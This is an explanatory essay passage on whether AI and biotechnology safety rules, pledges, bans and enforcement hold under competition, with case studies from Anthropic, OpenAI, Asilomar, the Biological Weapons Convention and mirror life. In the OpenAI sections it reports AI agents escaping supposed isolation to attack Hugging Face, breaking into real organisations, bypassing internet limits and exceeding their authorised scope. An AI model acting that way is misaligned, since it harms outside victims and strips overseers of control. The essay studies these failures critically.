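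### Uncertain failure and the choice to stop

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give reasons to think a serious AI failure would be hard to avoid, but they only assume that it is certain. The later paper treats even the destruction of humanity as uncertain. It describes four ways to survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do. If each had a 50 percent chance of working after the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6 percent. On the paper's most optimistic figures, it is one in 10,000. A failure that kills 10,000 people is presumably much more likely than either figure, but that does not make it certain.

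In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that the later paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that conflict need not end in destruction, but point out that countries deter one another because they have comparable power, and people might not have power comparable to that of superintelligent AI. They also say they never claimed to prove that attempts to align AI would fail.

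The climber argument can hold even if failure is not certain. If s is 0.1 and k is 0.2, cutting h from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the chance that a failure ever happens from 83 to 75 percent but raises the expected harm from 1.25D to 1.5D. To defeat the argument, a critic also has to show that the danger is likely to end soon enough, or that its growth will slow.

One way to slow its growth is to stop building more powerful systems. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists "capability restraint" with safety progress and risk evaluation as factors that make AI development safer. The argument gives no reason to oppose such restraint, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of the argument. In the model, a complete halt sets k to zero, and then any reduction in h helps as long as s is above zero,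 so a halt would make other safety work more useful.

Strict precautions are hard to maintain when they require people to give up large benefits. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of a rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the rule because more capable AI would be so beneficial.

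## Whether safety rules hold when they become costly

A ban on anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would be hard to keep because so many people would gain from breaking it. Milder rules have the same weakness to a lesser degree. An ethical rule is easy to follow while it requires little sacrifice, but following it may later mean giving up money, time or a lead over a rival. In most experiments on codes of ethics, participants have had little at stake. AI developers have made promises that later became much harder to keep, and their record of keeping them is mixed.

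### What reading a code changes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a test of whether it works that way, with 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the others learned that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to download the company's source code to a personal drive and finish the work at home. The ACM code made no statistically significant difference in any of them.

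One situation resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut their emissions when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write software that would evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) concluded from the study that codes have almost no effect, but the study can't support a claim that strong. McNamara and colleagues cautioned that a larger sample might have given significant results, and that they had measured intentions rather than conduct. On the emissions question, the professionals' answers are consistent with the code having any effect from lowering willingness to cheat by about 13 percentage points to raising it by about 24. The experiment could easily have missed the effect of a code that stopped one cheat in four, and such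 a code would be well worth having.

Another problem is that both groups had heard that ethics mattered, so the study shows only what a written code adds to a general appeal. Richards, Khan and colleagues made this criticism in *The influence of ethical principles and policy awareness priming* (2022), and also thought thirty seconds of reading was far too little. In their own experiment, which included a control group that received no reminder, 260 students judged pairs of scenarios in which one broke their university's computing rules and the other did not. The students could generally tell the two apart, but reminding them of the rules, or of the principles behind the rules, again did not help them do so. The experiment tested whether people understand a rule, not whether they follow it.

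In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) studied 225 students and professionals. They showed a multimedia version of the ACM code of ethics to a randomly chosen part of the group and found no measurable change in their answers. They suggested that researchers try something more active than showing people a code.

McNamara and colleagues did find one factor associated with different answers, which was whether students mentioned Dieselgate when asked if they recognised any news stories. None of the 19 who mentioned it would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow such scandals may be more scrupulous to begin with, so this doesn't show that the story changed anyone's mind. Still, teaching engineers about a disaster that people like them helped to cause takes little effort, and it might work better than a list of principles.

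### Promising in advance

Oaths have worked better than codes. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion.

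Oaths may have worked where codes had not because the players made a personal promise just before they were tempted. But McNamara and colleagues would have needed about 500 people in each group, roughly ten times as many professionals as they had, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in willingness to cheat from 40 to 31.5 percent. Some of the codes may therefore have had effects of this size that went undetected.

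Eleven of the 21 oaths had no significant effect, even though expert researchers had proposed and selected them, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best. A profession that writes its own oath, as Joy wanted scientists to do, therefore can't assume the oath will work. The sums in an online game are also tiny compared with what a company might gain from a powerful technology.

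The value of halving violations depends on how many people could cause the disaster. Suppose each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of breaking a vital rule, and an oath cuts this to 5 percent. With three laboratories, the chance that at least one breaks the rule falls from 27 to 14 percent. With a hundred, it falls only from nearly 100 percent to 99.4 percent. Such an oath would be useful in an industry with a few large developers but almost worthless against a technology that anyone could build.

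### Racing against a rival

None of these studies gave people a competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people and had each play a company developing a technology. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. If the players were level, they shared the prize.

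Only the winner, or both players if they tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows a player's average earnings, calculated from these rules, in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
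|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

At the two higher levels of risk, constant recklessness leaves a player worse off than if both players had stayed safe. But a player who skips a single precaution against a safe rival wins the whole prize at little risk. Players are therefore tempted to break the rule slightly, and a rival who sees this has good reason to do the same.

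The results did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks also did not predict how they played.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's last move best predicted a player's choice. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

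The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledged that these findings were exploratory and did not establish cause and effect.

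The game had no code or pledge to break, so it is evidence about competitive pressure and only indirectly about rules. If the copying is real, preventing the first breach matters more than it seems, because each breach makes others more likely.

### When the danger is shared

In the experiment, a reckless player risked only their own winnings. In an existential catastrophe, the rival would lose everything too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared risk may not make developers any more careful. In his model, two competitors race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and both lose the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

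Suppose, with invented figures, that deployment by either side has a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000, and that the first to deploy otherwise gains 100. The expected value of deploying first is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. The expected value of letting the rival deploy first is −200. Each side therefore wants to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the values would be −1,920 and −2,000. Going first would still be better by 80, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whichever side deploys first. Tan calls the conditions in which competitors deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

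The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, and at the same risk. If one side's restraint gave researchers time to reduce the danger from 20 to 10 percent, waiting would be worth −100, which is better than going first. Restraint also makes more sense before a race has begun. Tan cites a 2025 finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of moving first. Their players could still choose whether to race, whereas Tan's expect the opponent to speed up whatever they do. Tan would change the incentives by making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the winner's prize.

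A company that believes it is in Tan's situation can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still break a promise to wait. Its leaders would say that waiting would only let somebody else make the decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic dropped such a promise in February 2026 for much the same reason. It had made the promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

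The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of the *TIME* article, Anthropic now promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only under certain conditions. One condition was that Anthropic had a significant lead, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

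Keeping the old promise would have meant pausing for an unknown length of time while other developers carried on. Nobody outside the company can say how much it would have lost, but its leaders evidently judged the loss too large. Competition was also a foreseeable reason for breaking the promise, because a pledge to pause is needed most when a developer is tempted to keep going, and a strong rival is an obvious temptation.

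The change did not strictly break the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the new version, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to keep its commitments whatever happened. That impression could do harm, because a legislator who thought the most safety-conscious developer would stop at a fixed point might see less need for a law.

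There is a reasonable case for the revision. A lone pause might not have made anyone safer if it had merely put a less careful company in front. A modest promise that a company keeps may also be better than an ambitious one it abandons under pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. But Anthropic can revise these provisions too, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

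Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, but it later paused some of its work anyway, after something had gone wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, the company reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

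### OpenAI's pauses

For models at the "Critical" level, which is above "High", OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development as well as before deployment. But the 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The rule for development seems to have had some effect in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Of these cases, this is probably the closest to a written rule directly restraining a developer, though OpenAI applied the rule to itself and decided what would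 satisfy it.

By then another precaution, isolation, had failed. OpenAI had relied on it in July to keep its AI agents away from real targets while testing their hacking abilities, but agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August which found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. OpenAI's monitoring did not make up for the failure of isolation in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

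OpenAI contained the agents and then, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on the incident.

On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and only two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of customers, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. The rules restricted the release but did not prevent it. Whether this was a success depends on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI judged that itself.

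The new controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

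Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a planned launch over test results while competitors were releasing new models is better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause, because OpenAI had more to lose.

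But OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident after the attack on Hugging Face would have been very embarrassing. The company also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A harder test would be a model that worked well for customers and was expected to be very profitable, but that the company's researchers thought might be dangerous for reasons customers could not see.

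### What outside enforcement adds

A simple inequality shows what an enforceable rule can change. Let C be the cost to a company of following the rule, q the chance that others find out if it breaks the rule, and F what it loses if they do. A company that cares only about money will follow the rule if

C < q × F

Real companies also have leaders with consciences and employees who may resign, so some will follow a rule that fails this test. But ideally, a precaution against existential risk should not depend on such people.

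Outside checking raises q because an independent auditor who finds a breach can report it, while a company might never publish the results of its own test. The METR investigation reported its findings after the attack on Hugging Face, but an investigation after the event cannot prevent the first failure. Review before a model's release or a training run is more useful for prevention, if the reviewers have enough access and the company does not simply choose reviewers who will agree with it.

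The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, relies mainly on such checking. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. An outside auditor may make a company more careful about its safeguards, but if the audit goes badly, F is only what the company loses from the bad publicity.

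Some laws go further and make companies' own promises enforceable. GovAI notes that voluntary safety policies such as Anthropic's became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law does little to stop it from withdrawing a promise openly. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

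The European Union's AI Act sets requirements that a developer cannot rewrite. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to show whether the Commission would use them against a major developer when a great deal of money was at stake.

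Even a large fine may be too small to deter rule-breaking. Suppose a company has a yearly turnover of $50 billion, so the maximum fine of 3 percent is $1.5 billion, and regulators have a 50 percent chance of detecting a breach. The expected fine is at most $750 million. If following the rule means a delay that costs the company $2 billion, mostly in customers lost to rivals, breaking the rule is cheaper. Regulators' power to withdraw the model could still deter the company.

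A rule that binds everyone lowers C. If all the rivals had to accept the same delay, few customers would leave, and the cost might fall from $2 billion to $200 million, which would make the same fine more than enough.

Gan's model suggests that this effect could be very large. Like his model of a regulator, it starts with an 18-month period and an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but it has three laboratories racing each other. If all three followed a common rule on the share of computing power that goes to research, set to maximise their joint payoff, the period would stretch to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory followed that rule, its rivals would slow down only partly and the risk would fall much less.

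Requiring more safety work without limiting speed achieves less. In Gan's model, when a regulator makes every laboratory spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe is still about 54 percent. The White House accord does not slow the race in the model either, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before.

The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, and adjusted the strength of competition in the model until the laboratories chose to race at the assumed speed. So the model cannot show that real companies are racing this hard. It also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If the danger continued, the advantage of the common rule could be smaller. These doubts do not undermine the more modest point that a promise is easier to keep when rivals have to keep it too.

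A binding rule can still fail. The companies it covers may lobby to weaken it, and a developer in a country without the rule gains from everyone else's restraint. Safeguards can also fail without anyone deciding to break a rule, as the isolation of OpenAI's agents did, and a larger fine would not by itself have made that isolation work. Enforcement can make a company spend more on safeguards, but it can't guarantee they will work.

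### Which rules held

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 followed incidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing it misbehave in a test. By contrast, Anthropic's abandoned pledge would have required it to stop because it did not yet have adequate safeguards, perhaps before anything had gone wrong. Companies seem to find it easier to act on evidence of a particular fault than on a general threshold. If this pattern is real, it is a problem for precautions against existential risk, which have to work before the disaster they are meant to prevent.

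The length of the sacrifice may also matter. The August pauses lasted weeks, and the company could decide when to end them, whereas a pause under Anthropic's pledge could have lasted until somebody solved a hard research problem. OpenAI's September pause is a partial exception, because the company announced it without an end date.

Neither pattern rests on much evidence. The cases involve two companies in one year, and people noticed the patterns only after knowing the outcomes. Even three rules kept out of three would be weak evidence, since rules that hold only half the time would produce that result one time in eight. OpenAI's decisions were not independent, because the same leaders made them within about two months under the same public scrutiny. There may also be no record of cases where a rule quietly prevented a risky project or a company quietly ignored a rule.

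There is even less evidence about whether enforcement would have changed the outcome. Anthropic's pledge and the rules under which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra were both voluntary, so comparing them does not show what effect enforcement would have. The argument for binding rules rests mainly on companies' incentives and on Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its pledge because its competitors had not made the same one.

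## Whether giving up a technology is more reliable than guarding it

Rules that bind every company can fail, and so can the safeguards they require. Some people conclude, as Joy did, that the only dependable course is to give up the technology. But a ban or a pause is also a precaution, and it works only if people agree to it, keep to it and notice when somebody breaks it.

### What a ban has to get right

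When nobody is using a technology, fewer things have to work to keep people safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty careful laboratories keep a dangerous organism and each has a 0.1 percent chance of letting it escape in any year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one escape is about 78 percent. Now suppose that a ban closes all fifty, but one secret laboratory breaks the ban and operates for fifteen years with a yearly risk of 1 percent. Even with that violation, the chance of an escape falls to about 14 percent.

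The comparison depends on how many people cheat. Ten such secret laboratories would bring the chance of an escape back to 78 percent.

A breach may also be easier to detect when a technology is given up than when it is guarded. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) lists what regulators would have to observe to enforce different limits on AI developers. They would enforce a complete pause by checking that nobody was using computing power to train or improve models. A cap on monthly risk would require outside assessors to estimate the risk itself, which is much harder. A pause also becomes harder to check if it has exceptions. If developers may continue safety research, for example, inspectors have to make sure that the work really is safety research.

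Some technologies are also much easier to hide than others. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but somebody growing a pathogen for a weapon can use much the same equipment as a vaccine manufacturer.

### More's case against relinquishment

A month after Joy published his proposal, the philosopher Max More attacked it in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would not all give up technologies that offered great medical, material and military advantages. Governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect.

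That example is less one-sided than More made it sound. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, but only nine have them today. Controls on nuclear materials, security guarantees and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed the spread a great deal, though they did not stop it.

Like Kurzweil, More feared that a ban would leave powerful technologies to the least responsible people, so he thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none. He wanted open societies to speed up their research and develop defences. But he was open to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment where safer designs were available.

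Whether a partial ban backfires depends on whether the banned work moves elsewhere. If eighteen careful laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and two careless ones each have a 10 percent chance, the total risk is about 32 percent. A ban that closes only the careful laboratories lowers the risk to 19 percent if the number of careless ones stays the same, but raises it to 34 percent if two more careless ones open to take over the work. More's argument is therefore strong where customers, money and scientists will follow the work to another country, and weak otherwise. It is also stronger if the careful laboratories would have produced a defence against the careless ones.

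More's other objection was that relinquishment is unethical because of the benefits people would lose. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might win an eternity in heaven. More replied that giving up a technology requires a great sacrifice, since billions of people suffer from diseases that it might cure. He regarded ageing and death as a "serial extinction" already under way.

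This loss belongs in the calculation, but it is not enough to rule out relinquishment. If a technology would save a million lives a year, a twenty-year delay would mean 20 million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. This test would not have satisfied More, who wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. That view is coherent, but extinction would also end the pursuit of knowledge.

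*The Proactionary Principle* (2005) turned More's approach into a general rule. It places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, and it requires decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm, treat natural and technological risks alike, and set a date for reconsidering their decision. These are sensible requirements for any ban, especially the last, since a ban can remain in force after the reasons for it are gone.

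The principle fits existential risk less well. It gives proven threats priority over hypothetical ones, and allows restrictions to be considered only when a harm is both severe and significantly probable. No one can prove an extinction threat by experience, so on that basis it would always rank below diseases and accidents that happen every year. The principle also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, which would rank extinction higher, but it does not explain how to weigh an unproven irreversible threat against a proven temporary one.

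### Whether society supplies its own brakes

Joy feared that technology was heading for disaster with nothing to restrain it. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that he had overlooked what could restrain it because he was looking only at the technology. Courts, regulators, consumers, professional bodies and protesters all influence what people do with an invention, and these groups change as the technology does.

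Predictions about the spread of nuclear power have failed. In 1940 a physicist expected household supplies of uranium to heat homes and power cars within his lifetime. In 1974 nuclear experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Cost, public opposition, regulation and technical problems all held the industry back, although no government had banned it.

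Brown and Duguid's main example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, both its supporters and its opponents thought its spread was unstoppable. Within a few years, European regulators, Indian protesters and American consumers had forced companies to retreat. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter who declared food biotechnology "dead". One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize contaminated other crops.

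He was wrong. According to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes these crops, farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019. The restraints changed where and how the technology spread, but did not stop it. That may have been a good outcome for maize, but it would not be enough for an organism that must never leave the laboratory.

Brown and Duguid also warned against exaggerating threats. Thomas Malthus calculated in the eighteenth century that population would outgrow food supplies, and his reasoning helped justify harsh treatment of the poor in the nineteenth. Brown and Duguid feared that people who overestimated new dangers might likewise come to see civil liberties as a luxury.

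They correctly expected that self-replicating nanomachines would not exist by now. But they also thought that fluent conversation was well beyond machines and that robots would lack common sense for a long time. AI systems now converse fluently and do a growing share of the programming at the companies that build them. The delay before a technology arrives is one of the brakes their argument relies on, and experts can misjudge that delay in either direction.

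They recommended building new institutions rather than waiting for society to adapt by itself, and they hoped that warnings like Joy's would prompt people to prove him wrong. Their argument therefore supports early action more than complacency. It is weakest where the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to adapt.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have stopped their own research before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to take genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents and put them into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or join bacterial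 DNA to that of tumour viruses.

As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with rules. The rules matched the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment and still forbade the most dangerous ones. The researchers also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into formal guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

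The moratorium was unusually easy to keep. It lasted about seven months, affected a few laboratories that mostly depended on public money, and began before there was an industry with much to lose. Scientists followed the rules less strictly when the stakes rose. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into a cell) before the NIH had certified it. By its own account, the team destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

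Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause their research and use the time to design safeguards, but poor evidence that pausing prevents disasters, because the disaster they feared would probably not have happened anyway. The scientists also did not choose relinquishment over safeguards, since they ended the pause when they agreed on how to guard the work. The meeting left biological weapons off its agenda.

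### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system.

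The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, broke it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that concealed a weapons programme. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The extent of the weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. In 1994, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson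 showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

So a breach that involved a large workforce and killed dozens of people remained unproven for more than a decade. The treaty permits research for protection and other peaceful purposes, so even an inspector inside a laboratory might have had to judge what the work was for. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

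More could cite this case as an example of what he feared, since one side disarmed while the other secretly expanded its program. Yet the Soviet Union never used these weapons against the United States, which still had nuclear weapons to deter it. By disarming, the United States also removed one large source of accidents and stolen pathogens. Whether the treaty reduced the total danger depends on how many other countries would have built such weapons without it, which nobody knows. The Soviet case does show that a signed ban without inspections cannot justify giving up vaccines, disease surveillance or other defences.

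### The call not to create mirror life

Biologists are now trying to give up mirror bacteria before anyone has made one. Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil, oceans, plants and animals,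 and cause lethal infections in many species, including humans. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work.

This ban has several advantages over the earlier ones. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a very large effort, so there are few laboratories to watch. No company depends on selling mirror bacteria. The ban also preserves most of the benefits, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell.

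The call had no legal force, and in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, noted that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk. It is also difficult to decide where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Banning only the finished cell might leave just a short final step for anyone who ignored the ban, while banning every earlier step would give up more of the benefits. Nobody had yet come close to making such a cell, so the absence of violations was weak evidence that the call was working.

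### A world that would need constant watching

Bans on mirror life or biological weapons rest on the assumption that few people can break them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if almost anybody could. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

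One of his thought experiments concerns "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium that only well-resourced organisations can produce, but physicists did not know this in advance. If someone could have made a nuclear explosion by heating sand in a microwave oven, cities might not have survived.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve their common problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true.

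Even a small number of would-be attackers is enough to defeat ordinary policing. If one person in a million would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, there are 8,000 such people in the world, and a system that stops 99.9 percent of them misses eight. Giving up the technology helps little once the knowledge is public. Bostrom therefore considered much more extreme measures, including a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers alert officials to suspicious behaviour.

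Such a system could itself be a catastrophe. A government that could detect every attempt to build a bomb could also detect every attempt to organise an opposition, so a tyranny that controlled the system might last indefinitely. Bostrom listed a repressive world government among the existential risks in 2002, and in the later paper he acknowledged that even a surveillance system kept in reserve is dangerous, because somebody may switch it on. The system would also make errors. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people annually.

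The hypothesis does not justify building the panopticon now. A government would need good evidence that a black ball was close, and that surveillance would reduce the risk of devastation by more than it raised the risk of permanent tyranny. The case is better for narrow controls where dangerous work needs unusual materials. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens without watching anybody's home.

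### Building defences and limiting damage

People can try to have the defence ready before the threat instead of banning a technology. This is the idea behind Bostrom's differential technological development, which aims to change the order in which inventions arrive, whereas More advises accelerating the whole field.

Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine for Covid-19 in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. It would probably have taken longer if scientists had not already worked on mRNA vaccines for years. But eleven months would be far too slow against a disease that killed most people within a few weeks.

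It can be hard to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. Researchers who want to test a vaccine may need to keep or create the pathogen it protects against. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, which would mean that a programme meant to protect people from anthrax supplied the spores. A later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores had come from.

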